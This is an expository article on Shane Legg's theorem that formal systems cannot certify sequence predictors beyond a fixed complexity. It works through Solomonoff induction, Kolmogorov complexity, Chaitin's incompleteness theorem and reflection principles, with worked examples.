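# Unprovable predictive power and the claim that general intelligence must be found experimentally

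## The claim and the terms it is stated in

Sequence prediction means guessing the next symbol of a string from the symbols before it. Text, weather records and chess moves can all be coded as strings of 0s and 1s, so a program that could learn to predict a very wide range of strings would have much of what people mean by general intelligence. In 2006 Shane Legg, then a doctoral student at the Swiss research institute IDSIA and later a co-founder of DeepMind, proved that for any chosen level of complexity there are programs that learn to predict every sequence up to that level, but that each system of mathematical axioms has a level beyond which it cannot be used to prove that any particular program can do this. Legg concluded that beyond a moderate level of complexity, people can develop powerful artificial intelligence only by experiment.

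### Two wordings of the conclusion

Legg states the conclusion most strongly in the introduction to his 2006 technical report, IDSIA-12-06. He argues that because prediction is so fundamental to intelligence, developing powerful AI algorithms past a moderate complexity "can only be an experimental science". Legg (2006) is more guarded in the conference paper of the same year, *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, where he writes that work on very general prediction algorithms must at some point become "mainly an experimental endeavour".

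The reasons given for the two sentences also differ. In the technical report, the conclusion follows from the unprovability result. In the paper, Legg gives a more modest reason, that very complex theories are difficult to work with, before he states the unprovability result. A reader could therefore accept the paper's sentence while rejecting everything he says about unprovability.

The work began as a few short proofs, which Legg's colleague Alexey Chernov encouraged him to turn into a full paper. Legg had put some of the results into a text for the Kurt Gödel Society in Vienna in April 2006, and he presented the full paper in Barcelona that October. Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008), in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, compared the theorem with what theorists can guarantee about learning by Bayes' rule and kept the word "mainly", as did Legg (2008) in his doctoral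 thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*. The fifth chapter of the thesis contains the fullest version of the argument. Its opening follows the technical report's introduction closely, but Legg replaced the sentence about experimental science with one saying that the result "significantly constrains our ability to design and analyse" powerful algorithms.

### What Legg proved and what he inferred

Only one part of the claim is a theorem. Legg's theorem states that, under its assumptions, no proof in a formal system can establish that a given program is a predictor stronger than a certain limit, which depends on the system.

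Legg proves that strong predictors must be long programs, but the claim that they are too complicated for anyone to analyse in practice is a judgement. A long program need not be hard to understand. A telephone directory with a ten-line search routine attached is a very long program, yet a student could easily prove it correct. We can't tell from length alone whether strong predictors resemble the directory or a tangle of a million interacting rules.

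The step to "therefore people must find them by experiment", which I will call the experimental claim, is also a judgement, and it needs several further premises. One is that mathematics can produce a strong predictor only together with a proof of its strength, but a person might well write a good program for good reasons without proving anything about it. Another is that experiment succeeds where proof fails. A third is that powerful AI needs the kind of strength the theorem is about. Legg supports this last premise by arguing that an agent that acts to gain rewards must predict which actions will bring them, so limits on predictors also apply to agents. That seems right for an agent that has to cope with every environment up to some level of complexity, but it is less clear for one that has to cope only with the environments it is likely to meet.

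### Solomonoff's method and the question it left

Legg's question came out of a method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Solomonoff treated every program that prints a string of bits as a hypothesis about the data, and gave a program of length k the starting weight 2^(−k). To predict the next bit, the method discards every program whose output disagrees with the data so far and takes a weighted vote among the rest. Suppose the data are 0101. A 10-bit program that prints 01 forever and a 14-bit program that prints 0101 and then only 1s both fit, but the shorter one has 2^4 = 16 times the weight, so between these two the weighted vote favors 0 as the next bit.

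If a program of k bits produces the data, the method makes at most k wrong guesses, so it makes at most 100 errors on a sequence with a 100-bit program, however long the sequence runs. With a suitable coding of programs, the starting weights add up to at most 1. Whenever the vote goes wrong, at least half of the remaining weight belonged to programs that predicted the wrong bit or printed nothing further, and the method discards it. After e wrong guesses, at most 2^(−e) of the weight is left. The program producing the data is never discarded and keeps its weight of 2^(−k), so e cannot exceed k. Solomonoff proved a similar bound for data that involve chance. Legg and colleagues explain it by comparison with teaching, where a learner working alone makes a total error no larger than the number of bits a teacher would need to state the truth.

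No computer can carry out the method exactly. It would have to take the vote knowing which of the surviving programs will ever print another bit, and no general procedure can distinguish a program that will never print one from a program that is slow. A computer can approximate the weights from below by running more programs for longer, but it cannot determine how close the approximation is. Hutter (2006), in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, credited Solomonoff with completing the Bayesian framework by supplying a universal choice of both hypotheses and starting weights. Legg, whose thesis Hutter supervised, agreed that the problem of prediction might be called solved if the solution were computable.

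Practical methods existed, and several look like cut-down versions of Solomonoff's. The Lempel–Ziv algorithm, a standard technique for compressing files, also works as a predictor, because data that can be predicted well can be stored in less space. Such methods find some regularities and miss others. In the thesis, Legg calls the practical descendants of the universal theories "a mere shadow" of the originals, and asks whether researchers had simply not yet found the right conversion or whether something more fundamental prevented it. He knew that no computable method could fully match Solomonoff's, because for every computable predictor there is some computable sequence on which it guesses wrong at every step. The open question was whether a short, elegant program could at least learn all the sequences up to some high level of complexity. He needed the definitions below to state that question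 precisely.

### Sequences, predictors and learning

A computable sequence is an infinite string of 0s and 1s that some program prints symbol by symbol. Examples are 010101… and the binary digits of π. An example of a sequence that is not computable comes from numbering all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, then writing a 1 in place k if program k eventually stops and a 0 if it runs forever. No program prints the resulting string. Legg leaves such sequences aside because no algorithm can predict them.

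A predictor is a program that takes any finite string of bits, always halts, and outputs a guess at the next bit. "Always guess 0" and "guess the opposite of the last bit" are both predictors. A program that searches for a pattern and runs forever if it finds none is not a predictor, even if the guesses it does make are excellent. The guess is a single bit, not a probability. Legg considered predictors that guess at random or output probabilities, and found that they complicate the argument without avoiding the difficulty.

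A predictor p learns a sequence of bits x₁x₂x₃… if it makes only finitely many wrong guesses on it. This means there is some number N such that p(x₁…xₙ) = xₙ₊₁ for every n ≥ N, where p(x₁…xₙ) is the predictor's guess for the next bit given the first n. The definition goes back to work on learning in the limit by E. Mark Gold and J. M. Barzdin in the 1960s and 1970s.

This standard is very generous in most respects. Suppose a sequence opens with the results of 10,000 coin tosses and continues with 0s forever. "Always guess 0" gets about 5,000 of the tosses wrong and everything after them right, so it learns the sequence. It would still have learned the sequence after ten billion errors, provided the errors then stopped. Nobody needs to know when the last error has passed, and each guess may use any amount of time and memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* points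 out that some computable functions may need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply, and Legg lets his predictors compute those too. This generosity makes his negative results stronger, because the predictors he considers include every one that could run on a real machine.

The standard is strict in one respect, though. Consider a sequence of 0s with a 1 in every thousandth place. A predictor that always guesses 0 is right 99.9 per cent of the time, which might be good enough for an engineer, but it fails Legg's definition because it never stops making errors.

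### Complexity, C_n and P_n

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on some fixed universal machine (one that can run any program). K is very small for 010101…. For the sequence of 10,000 coin tosses followed by 0s, K is almost certainly close to 10,000 bits, because fair coin tosses have no pattern that would shorten the program, so it has to contain them more or less verbatim. For a predictor, K is the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses on every input.

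A sequence's complexity depends on the machine, but only within a bound. Any universal machine can run programs written for any other if it first reads an interpreter of fixed length. If an interpreter of at most 2,000 bits is enough in each direction, the complexity of any sequence differs by at most 2,000 bits between the two machines. Most of Legg's inequalities therefore hold "up to a constant", and he marks them with a small plus sign. A constant of this size hardly matters when complexities are in the millions of bits, but it can be larger than a complexity in the hundreds.

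C_n is the set of computable sequences with Kolmogorov complexity at most n. It is finite because there are only 2^(n+1) − 1 strings of n bits or fewer, and so at most that many programs. For n = 10 that limit is 2,047, and the set has fewer sequences than that because many programs stop, get stuck or print the same sequence as another. The set gains sequences as n grows and never loses any.

P_n is the set of predictors that learn every sequence in C_n. Membership becomes more demanding as n grows, and a single failure excludes a predictor. For example, the predictor that always guesses 0 learns the coin-toss sequence above, and would still learn it with a billion tosses in place of 10,000, so there is no limit to the complexity of the sequences it can learn. But it gets every bit of 1111… wrong, and a very short program prints that sequence, so the predictor is not in P_n once n is large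 enough for C_n to include 1111…. Legg calls a predictor powerful if it belongs to P_n for a large n. It must therefore learn all the simpler sequences, and learning a few very complex ones does not count towards its power.

### Formal systems and what they can prove

The statement p ∈ P_n means that the program p halts with a guess on every finite string and eventually stops making errors on each sequence in C_n. Both conditions cover infinitely many cases, which mathematicians settle by proof.

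A formal system F consists of axioms and rules of inference whose proofs a program can check and list. Peano arithmetic, the usual set of axioms for the whole numbers, is an example. One of its axioms is that 0 does not come directly after any whole number, and another group of axioms permits proof by induction. Programs are strings of bits, which can be coded as numbers, so a statement about what a program does can be written as a statement about numbers, and Peano arithmetic can express p ∈ P_n. A program can list every proof in Peano arithmetic by going through all strings of symbols in order of length and checking whether each one is a correct proof.

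F is consistent if no contradiction is provable in it, and sound if everything provable in it is true. Every sound system is consistent, since the two halves of a contradiction cannot both be true, but some consistent systems are not sound. One example is Peano arithmetic with the added axiom "Peano arithmetic contains a contradiction". By a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931, this system is consistent if Peano arithmetic is, but mathematicians take the added axiom to be false, so the system is not sound. Legg states his theorem for consistent systems, although his proof assumes that any statement about predictors that is provable in the system is true.

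The theorem is that every consistent formal system F that can express statements of the form p ∈ P_n has a limit, a number m such that for every n greater than m and every predictor p in P_n, F contains no proof that p ∈ P_n. The limit depends on the system and is the same for every predictor, so a cleverer choice of p does not get around it. Another system may have a higher limit, but it still has one.

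## Why a powerful predictor must be a long program

The proof of Legg's theorem uses two facts. Every predictor in P_n is at least about n bits long, and some predictor in P_n is only slightly longer than that. Both facts have short proofs that require no knowledge of formal systems.

### A sequence that defeats a given predictor

For any predictor p, a program can print a sequence on which p is always wrong by running p and printing the opposite of each guess. It runs p on the empty string and prints the opposite bit as x₁, then runs p on x₁ and prints the opposite bit as x₂, and so on, so that xₙ₊₁ = 1 − p(x₁…xₙ) for every n. If p always guesses 0, the result is 1111…. If p guesses 0 at the start and afterwards repeats the last bit it saw, the result is 101010…. A more sophisticated p usually gives a less regular sequence.

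The sequence is computable because p halts on every string. If p ran forever on some input, the printing program would stop producing terms at that point.

The printing program consists of p plus fixed instructions for feeding p its inputs and flipping its outputs. These instructions have the same length, c, for every p. If we use the shortest program for p, the printing program for the opposite-bit sequence, ω, is K(p) + c bits long, so K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c.

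Suppose p is in P_n, so it learns every sequence in C_n. Since p gets every bit of ω wrong, it does not learn ω. Therefore ω is not in C_n, and K(ω) > n. Because K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c, we get the lower bound K(p) > n − c.

Suppose the flipping instructions take 300 bits. Then a predictor must be longer than 9,700 bits to learn every sequence that a program of at most 10,000 bits can print. The proof sets no limit on how long the predictor may run, so a shorter program cannot escape the bound by running longer. Legg adds that a similar bound holds if the measure of complexity also counts the time or memory spent on each symbol, because flipping one bit takes almost no time or memory.

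The construction is older. In the thesis, Legg describes the elementary results as well known and claims only the proofs as his own. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam used a similar argument against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which Putnam took to be a search for a universal method of inference. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, presents Putnam's argument as a conflict between the requirement that a method come to predict every computable sequence and the requirement that it be computable. Solomonoff's method meets only the first. The argument does not apply to it because no program can compute its guesses and print the opposite.

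Legg's argument depends on how simple a sequence can be and still defeat a given predictor. Putnam's argument shows that every computable predictor fails on some sequence, but it allows that a good short predictor might fail only on sequences far more complex than any people care about. The inequality K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c rules that out, because it means that each predictor p fails on some sequence ω that is no more complex than p itself, up to a constant.

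### Why random guessing does not help

The opposite-bit program must compute p's guess. If p tosses coins, nobody can know its guess in advance, but a program can still calculate how likely each guess is and print the less likely one.

If p guesses 1 with probability q, a finite calculation cannot always determine whether q is exactly ½ or slightly less, so the printing program must use an estimate. Leshem (2026) proves in *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* that a rough estimate is enough. The program calculates q to within 1/6, then prints 0 if the estimate is at least ½ and 1 if it is lower. When it prints 0, q is more than ½ − 1/6 = 1/3, so p wrongly guesses 1 with probability above 1/3. When it prints 1, q is less than ½ + 1/6 = 2/3, so p wrongly guesses 0 with probability above 1/3. Therefore p makes at least N/3 errors on average over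 the first N guesses.

If p tosses new coins for each guess, its chance of getting any particular run of 50 guesses right is below (2/3)^50, or less than two in a billion. The probability that it eventually stops making mistakes is zero, so it does not learn the sequence. A finer estimate of q brings the error rate as close to ½ as desired, and Legg concludes that such a predictor does no better than chance.

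Statisticians had met the same obstacle in weather forecasting. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30 per cent of the days when they forecast a 30 per cent chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. In *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, Oakes (1985) imagined a world in which the chance of rain depends on the forecast, so that a forecast of 30 per cent, for example, makes the true chance 80 per cent. Every forecasting method is badly calibrated in some world of this kind. Legg found a related observation in a comment by the statistician Philip Dawid, who did not ask how complex the sequences that cause the problem were.

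### A predictor built around one number

If P_n were empty for every large n, the unprovability theorem would be trivial, because no sound system proves a false statement. So Legg also needs to show that powerful predictors exist.

An obvious prediction method is to go through all programs of at most n bits in a fixed order, find the first whose output agrees with the data so far, and guess whatever it prints next. Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys*, a study of what computable learners can and cannot do, calls this learning by enumeration. If we ignore the limits of computation, it always works, because each wrong program eventually disagrees with the data and only finitely many wrong programs come before the first right one.

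A computer cannot tell a slow program from one that will never print another symbol, which is also why it cannot run Solomonoff's method. A method that waits for the next symbol may wait forever, and one with a time limit may abandon a correct but slow program. The method also cannot restrict itself to programs that never get stuck because, as Belot explains, no program can list exactly the programs that always give an output.

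The programmer could supply the missing information as a table that marks each program of at most n bits as printing forever or not. But the table would need 2^(n+1) − 1 entries, which for n = 100 is more than 10^30 bits. Legg's proof replaces the table with a single number h, the count of programs of at most n bits that print forever. With h built in, and k bits of data seen so far, the predictor makes its next guess as follows:

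1. Run all programs of at most n bits side by side until h of them have each printed k + 1 symbols.
2. Among those h programs, pick the first in alphabetical order whose first k symbols match the data.
3. Guess that program's next symbol, or 0 if none of the h programs matches.

The wait in step 1 always ends, because h programs print forever and each eventually prints k + 1 symbols. The program therefore halts on every string and is a predictor.

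The predictor learns every sequence in C_n. Only finitely many programs print finitely many symbols, so their outputs have a maximum length, L. While k + 1 is at most L, the first h programs to print k + 1 symbols may include some that will later stop, and the predictor may follow one of those and guess wrongly. Once k + 1 exceeds L, only programs that print forever can print that many symbols. There are exactly h of these, so the predictor has all of them and no others. At least one prints the sequence being observed. Each of the others either prints the same sequence or differs from it at some place. Once the data include the first difference for each program that differs, every program that still matches is correct, and the predictor makes no more errors.

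The number h is less than 2^(n+1), so it takes at most n + 1 binary digits. The predictor must also record where those digits end, for which Legg allows 2 log₂(n + 1) bits. If the programmer pads h with zeros to n + 1 digits, the predictor can also calculate n from the number of digits. The total is less than n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1) + c′ bits, where c′ covers the rest of the code. For n = 1,000,000 that is about 1,000,041 bits plus c′, which is only about 41 bits above the lower bound of 1,000,000 − c, apart from the two constants.

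### A machine with seven programs

An invented machine with n = 2 shows why h has to be exactly right. There are seven programs of length 0 to 2: the empty program, 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11. Suppose that the empty program, 0 and 1 print nothing, and that the other four behave like this:

| Program | Output | Steps per symbol |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0000… | 1 |
| 01 | 0101… | 2 |
| 10 | 1100, then nothing more | 3 |
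| 11 | 1111… | 100 |

Three programs print forever, so h = 3. Suppose the data is 1111…, the output of the slow program. We can compare the predictor that has 3 built in with versions that have 2 or 4.

| Data so far | Guess with 2 | Guess with 3 | Guess with 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0, wrong | 0, wrong | 0, wrong |
| 1 | 0, wrong | 1, right | 1, right |
| 11 | 0, wrong | 0, wrong | 0, wrong |
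| 111 | 0, wrong | 0, wrong | 1, right |
| 1111 | 0, wrong | 1, right | never halts |
| 11111 | 0, wrong | 1, right | never halts |

With 3 built in, the predictor starts badly. For each of the first four guesses, programs 00, 01 and 10 finish long before program 11, and program 10 leads the predictor to one correct guess and then a wrong one. But program 10 never prints a fifth symbol, so the predictor can't make its fifth guess until program 11 has printed five symbols, at step 500. Program 11 fits the data, and every later guess is right. The same predictor makes no errors on 0000… and one error on 0101…, so it learns all three sequences in C_2 and belongs to P_2.

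The version with 4 hangs on the fifth guess because it waits for a fourth program to print five symbols, and only three ever do. It therefore isn't a predictor, although its first four guesses are better than the correct version's.

With 2 built in, the program halts on every string, so it is a predictor. But programs 00 and 01 always finish first, and it never considers program 11. It guesses 0 forever and gets every bit wrong. In general, a number that is too low can make the predictor miss the sequences that are slowest to compute.

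### Why nobody can calculate h

The lower bound also implies that no 500-bit program can calculate h from n for every n. If one existed, a programmer could put it into the predictor in place of the digits of h and add the value of n, which takes only 20 bits when n is a million. The result would be a member of P_n for n = 1,000,000 that was perhaps a few thousand bits long, which is shorter than the lower bound allows. By the same reasoning, no program that outputs n and h together can be shorter than n minus a constant. The digits of h therefore have almost as little pattern as a series of coin tosses, and nearly all of the predictor's length goes into storing them.

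The rest of the predictor is a page of ordinary code. The predictor belongs to P_n if the number in it is correct, as shown above. Like the telephone directory with its search routine, it is long but not hard to understand, and the only difficulty is finding out whether the number is correct. But this predictor is impractical, because for n = 100 it has to run more than 10^30 programs side by side before each guess. A predictor fast enough to use might be much harder to understand.

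### Short predictors that learn complex sequences

The lower bound does not rule out a simple program learning to predict a complex sequence. For any single computable sequence, a predictor need be only slightly longer than the program that generates the sequence. It can count the bits seen so far, run that program one symbol further and output the result. Often a far shorter predictor will do. A predictor that always guesses 0 is a weak example of this, because the complex part of any sequence it learns is over before its guesses become consistently correct.

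Legg gives a better example in the thesis, a block of a million coin tosses repeated forever. The complexity of this sequence is close to a million bits, and it stays close to a million if any number of bits are cut from the beginning, because a program for the rest needs only a few dozen more bits to recover the block. Yet a very short predictor can learn the sequence, since it gets the block from the data and doesn't have to contain it. For each pair of numbers a and b, starting with the smallest, the predictor checks whether the data consist of any a bits followed by a repeating block of b bits. It takes the first pair that fits and guesses that the block will continue. Its guesses are about as good as coin tosses during the first million bits, but soon after the block begins to repeat, it finds the pattern and makes no more errors.

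This predictor does not need h, because checking whether a block repeats always finishes. Legg notes that a more sophisticated version can learn every primitive recursive sequence. These are the sequences that a program can print using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before the loop starts. Such programs never get stuck, so a predictor can list them all and use the first that fits the sequence so far. The class is enormous, and Leshem points out that its programs may take astronomically long to run.

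The lower bound still applies to this predictor. Suppose it is 5,000 bits long and the flipping instructions again take 300 bits. Then it gets every bit wrong on a sequence that a 5,300-bit program can print, even though it learns some sequences with a complexity of ten billion bits.

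## Why no formal system can certify such predictors beyond a fixed size

According to Legg's theorem, each formal system F has a limit m such that F contains no proof of p ∈ P_n for any n above m. Legg modelled his proof on one the mathematician Gregory Chaitin found in the early 1970s. Chaitin's proof in turn comes from an old paradox about definitions.

### The Berry paradox and Chaitin's theorem

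Bertrand Russell was the first to discuss the paradox in print, and he credited it to G. G. Berry, a junior librarian at Oxford. It concerns the phrase "The smallest positive integer not definable in under sixty letters". Only finitely many English phrases have under sixty letters, so they define only finitely many integers, and there must be a smallest positive integer that none of them defines. But the phrase has fifty-seven letters and seems to define that integer.

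The paradox arises because "definable" has no exact meaning. If a definition must be a program that prints the object, the length of the shortest definition is the object's Kolmogorov complexity K. Berry's phrase then becomes "the first string with complexity above k". There is no contradiction, because this phrase is not a program, and nobody can turn it into a short one, since no program can calculate K for every string.

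Chaitin's version replaces "the first string with complexity above k" with "the first string that F proves to have complexity above k", which a program can search for by listing F's proofs. *Kolmogorov complexity as a language* (2011) points out that this search finds the string whose proof comes first in the list, not necessarily the smallest such string.

Chaitin's theorem is that for every suitable formal system F there is a number L such that F cannot prove K(x) > L for any particular string x. To prove it, take a program that lists the proofs of F one by one, stops at the first proof of a statement of the form K(x) > k, and prints x. Suppose the axioms of F and the instructions for listing and checking proofs take 50,000 bits. If k = 1,000,000, the program needs another 20 bits for k and about 10 to mark where its digits end, so it is about 50,030 bits long.

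If the search succeeded, this program would print a string x of complexity at most 50,030, so F's proof that K(x) > 1,000,000 would be a proof of something false. So if everything provable in F is true, the search runs forever, and F contains no proof of K(x) > 1,000,000 for any x. The same argument works for every k from about 50,030 upwards, so L can be 50,030 in this invented example.

The unprovable statements are nearly all true. There are fewer than 2^(L+1) programs of length L or less, so fewer than 2^(L+1) strings have a complexity of L or less. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) therefore states in its version of the theorem that K(x) > L is true but unprovable for all but finitely many strings x.

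### Legg's proof

Legg replaced complex strings with powerful predictors. The proof in Legg's thesis has the following steps:

1. Fix n, and let T_n be the set of all statements p ∈ P_n, one for each program p. A program can tell from the form of a statement whether it belongs to T_n.
2. Write a program s that lists the proofs of F until it reaches a proof of a statement in T_n, then prints the program p from that statement and halts.
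3. The length of s is a constant, which covers F and the search instructions, plus about log₂ n bits for the number n.
4. Suppose that s halts. Then K(p) is at most about log₂ n plus a constant.
5. Since p is in P_n, K(p) is also greater than n − c, by the lower bound on the length of powerful predictors.
6. When n is large enough, steps 4 and 5 contradict each other. Therefore s never halts, and F contains no proof of any statement in T_n.

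Step 4 needs a small addition because, for a predictor p, K(p) is the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses as p, whereas s prints the text of p. A program can make those guesses by running s and then running the printed program on the data. The extra instructions have the same length for every n, so they only change the constant.

The 2006 paper has a misprint at this step. Legg writes that K(p) is greater than a quantity of order log₂ n, but the proof requires K(p) to be smaller, because two lower bounds cannot contradict each other. The thesis states the inequality correctly.

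With the same invented figures, a program of about 50,030 bits can search F for a predictor in P_n with n = 1,000,000. If the flipping instructions in the lower bound take 300 bits, any such predictor is longer than 999,700 bits, so the search cannot succeed. This conflict disappears only when n falls to about 50,300, and below that the argument does not rule out a proof.

The theorem holds because strong predictors have no short programs, yet a system that could certify one would make such a program possible. The program would need only the axioms of F, the number n, and instructions to search for a proof and run the predictor it certifies. The search covers every proof in F, including any that a person might find by insight, so ingenuity does not help. Allowing very long proofs does not help either, since s may run for any length of time.

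The proof does not depend on whether p is hard to understand. It applies even to the predictor built around h, the count of programs of at most n bits that print forever, where only the value of h is in doubt. Legg also notes that every T_n contains infinitely many true statements. This is true because a programmer can lengthen any member of P_n with instructions that do nothing, and every longer version makes the same guesses.

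### A shorter route through Chaitin's theorem

Legg remarks that his proof is similar in structure to Chaitin's. His theorem also follows from Chaitin's in a few lines if F can prove the lower bound. This is a mild requirement, because the proof of the lower bound only involves flipping a program's output and comparing the lengths of two programs, and Peano arithmetic is strong enough for both.

Suppose F proves that p ∈ P_n. By the lower bound, F also proves that every program making the same guesses as p is longer than n − c bits. Adding a few instructions to any program that prints the text of p gives a program that makes the same guesses as p. So F proves, with a slightly larger c, that the text of p has complexity above n − c. By Chaitin's theorem, F proves no such statement once n − c reaches L. Therefore n cannot exceed L + c.

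This derivation shows that the difficulty comes from proving incompressibility. A proof that p belongs to P_n also proves that p cannot be compressed to fewer than n − c bits, and Chaitin's theorem rules out such proofs for any long string, whether it is a predictor, a novel or a record of coin tosses. The derivation gives L + c only as an upper bound on Legg's limit, so F may stop certifying predictors at a much smaller n.

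### Whether consistency is enough

Legg assumes only that F is consistent, but step 5 requires F to be sound, at least for statements about predictors. The step infers that p is in P_n from F's proof that it is. Other accounts of Chaitin's theorem assume soundness explicitly. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) gives the proof-search argument for sound systems, and *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) assumes that all theorems are true.

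Taken literally, Legg's hypothesis is too weak, because a toy system that nobody would use satisfies it. The system has no rules of inference, and its axioms are all the statements p ∈ P_n, for every program p and every n. It can express the required statements, and it is consistent because it contains no proof of any negation. It also proves every true statement p ∈ P_n, along with a great many false ones, so there is no n beyond which its proofs stop.

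*On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (Salehi and Seraji, 2016) proves Chaitin's theorem for every consistent system that contains Robinson arithmetic, a weak set of axioms without induction, and whose theorems a program can list. The proof uses the fact that a false statement K(x) > k always has a finite refutation, because some program of at most k bits prints x and halts, and Robinson arithmetic can verify that run step by step. A system that also proved K(x) > k would contain a contradiction, so whenever a consistent system of this kind proves K(x) > k, the statement is true.

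A false statement p ∈ P_n may have no finite refutation. In the earlier example with seven programs, the version of the predictor with 4 built in hangs on its fifth guess. An observer cannot tell by watching it, for any length of time, whether it has hung or is only slow. A consistent system can therefore prove that a program belongs to P_n when it does not.

An argument through Chaitin's theorem repairs the proof. Suppose that F is consistent, proves the lower bound, and can verify any computation that halts. Suppose also that F proves some statement p ∈ P_n with n = 1,000,000, and let p be the first such program that Legg's search finds. From the lower bound, F proves that K(p) is greater than 999,700. But the search program, which is only about 50,030 bits long, halts and prints p. F can verify that run, so F also proves that K(p) is at most about 50,030. This contradicts the assumption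 that F is consistent. The argument does not assume that p is actually in P_n.

The repair is an analysis of the proof and does not appear in Legg's text. Its conclusion is slightly stronger than his, since above the limit a system of this kind proves no statement p ∈ P_n, whether true or false. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, even the unsound system made of Peano arithmetic and the axiom "Peano arithmetic contains a contradiction" has a limit.

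### The price of a new axiom

For every predictor p in P_n, some sound formal system can prove that p is in P_n. Peano arithmetic with p ∈ P_n added as an axiom is one such system, and the proof takes one line. The search argument gives a lower bound on how much information such an axiom must contain.

Suppose someone adds an axiom to the 50,000-bit system F and can then certify a predictor in P_n for n = 1,000,000. A program that searches the new system must also contain the axiom, so its length is about 50,030 bits plus the length of the axiom. By the lower bound, the total must exceed 999,700 bits, so the axiom takes at least about 950,000 bits to describe, even when fully compressed. One axiom that suffices is "exactly h programs of at most 1,000,000 bits print forever", with the correct number for h. This takes a little over a million bits to write down, and with it F can prove that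 the predictor built around h belongs to P_n. So certifying a predictor in P_n requires adding about n bits of information, less what F already contains.

The calculation above works because a proof of p ∈ P_n implies something about the complexity of p. It does not need the general rule Chaitin suggested, which *On Chaitin’s Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* (2023) restates as "the theorems weigh no more than the theory". That rule attracted criticism, and it fails if weight simply means complexity, because Peano arithmetic proves x = x for every number x, however complex, and such a proof implies nothing about the complexity of x.

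If one system proves everything that another proves, its limit is at least as high. But adding an axiom does not always raise the limit, and the length of the axioms does not determine it. The *Lecture Notes* describe the constant in Chaitin's theorem as roughly equal to the complexity of the system. Raatikainen, in *On Interpreting Chaitin’s Incompleteness Theorem*, rejects that interpretation and gives counterexamples to the idea that the constant measures a system's strength. The safe conclusion is that a long description is necessary for a high limit but not sufficient.

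Lengthening a formal system's description may add little to what it can prove, as random axioms show. If we toss a coin n times and call the result x, we can add to Peano arithmetic the axiom that the complexity of x is at least n − 1000. This axiom is false with a probability below 2^(−1000), and for large n it raises Chaitin's L enormously. Yet Bienvenu, Romashchenko and colleagues (2013), in *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity*, prove that it is almost useless. If the coin tosses lead to a proof of a statement chosen in advance, such as p ∈ P_n for a particular p, with a probability greater than the accepted risk of a false axiom, then Peano arithmetic could already prove that statement. This is because, when enough of the possible axioms imply the statement, Peano arithmetic can prove by counting that at least one of those axioms is true, and the statement follows without any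 tosses.

A carefully chosen string is far more useful. Let r be the first string of n bits, in alphabetical order, that no program shorter than n bits prints, and add the axiom that no such program prints r. Now run all the shorter programs until they have printed every n-bit string that comes before r. Bienvenu and colleagues show that any program of at most n − c bits that is still running at that point will run forever, where c is a constant that does not depend on n. If it stopped later, its running time would be enough to identify r, and r would have a description shorter than n bits. One axiom therefore settles which programs of up to n − c bits halt. But the new system still proves no statement K(x) > n + c. Knowing which programs halt also need not reveal h, because whether a program prints forever is in general a harder question than whether it halts.

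No mechanical procedure can supply the right axioms. Given a consistent system, Gödel's method mechanically constructs a true statement that the system does not prove. For Chaitin's theorem, however, Salehi and Seraji show that an algorithm can calculate a suitable L from the axioms of F, but that no algorithm can produce, for every such F, a string whose complexity exceeds L. For predictors, the lower bound directly implies a similar result, that no program can print a member of P_n for every n.

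### Reflection principles and endless progressions

Someone who trusts F has reason to trust some statements that F cannot prove. The best-known example is the statement that F is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

*Kolmogorov complexity as a language* credits Kritchman and Raz with a proof of this from Chaitin's theorem. They based it on the paradox of the surprise examination, in which students rule out the days of the week one at a time. For n larger than L, call an n-bit string incompressible if no shorter program prints it. At least one such string exists, because there are more n-bit strings than shorter programs. If there were exactly one, F could verify short programs for all the others and so prove that the remaining string was incompressible, which Chaitin's theorem forbids. So there are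 at least two, and the same reasoning rules out exactly two, exactly three and so on. If F could prove its own consistency, it could carry out every step itself and would eventually prove a contradiction, that there are more incompressible n-bit strings than n-bit strings.

Adding the statement "F is consistent" therefore gives a stronger system. The local reflection principle goes further and adds, for every sentence φ of arithmetic, the axiom "if F proves φ, then φ". The uniform reflection principle also covers statements about a variable number, with axioms of the form "for every x, if F proves φ(x), then φ(x)". The enlarged system still cannot prove its own consistency, so one can repeat the step as often as one likes.

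In 1939 Alan Turing studied what happens when the repetition continues past every finite stage. Stage ω combines all the finite stages, and stage ω + 1 adds the new axioms for stage ω. Turing proved that every true statement of the form "no number has this property", where a program can check the property, is provable at stage ω + 1 of some such progression. In 1962 Solomon Feferman proved that with uniform reflection every true statement of arithmetic is provable at some stage. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) establishes which stage is needed for statements of different logical forms. It implies that every true statement of the form p ∈ P_n is provable from Peano arithmetic at stage ω + 1 along a suitable order.

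This result is compatible with Legg's theorem because it depends on choosing a suitable description of the stages. Stating the axioms of stage ω + 1 in the language of arithmetic requires a program that describes the stages, and different descriptions of the same stages can give systems with different theorems. In the proofs, the description is chosen to encode the statement φ. Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, explains that Turing's proof doesn't use the added consistency statements, and that working out what the resulting system is committed to requires knowing whether φ is true. Turing himself wrote that "this completeness theorem as usual is of no value," because choosing the description assumes that φ is true.

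A program can list the proofs at stage ω + 1 only if it contains the description of the stages, so the search argument limits how short that description can be. If F has 50,000 bits and n is 1,000,000, a system at that stage can prove p ∈ P_n only if the description is roughly 950,000 bits long. The description then contains the information that an added axiom would otherwise have contained.

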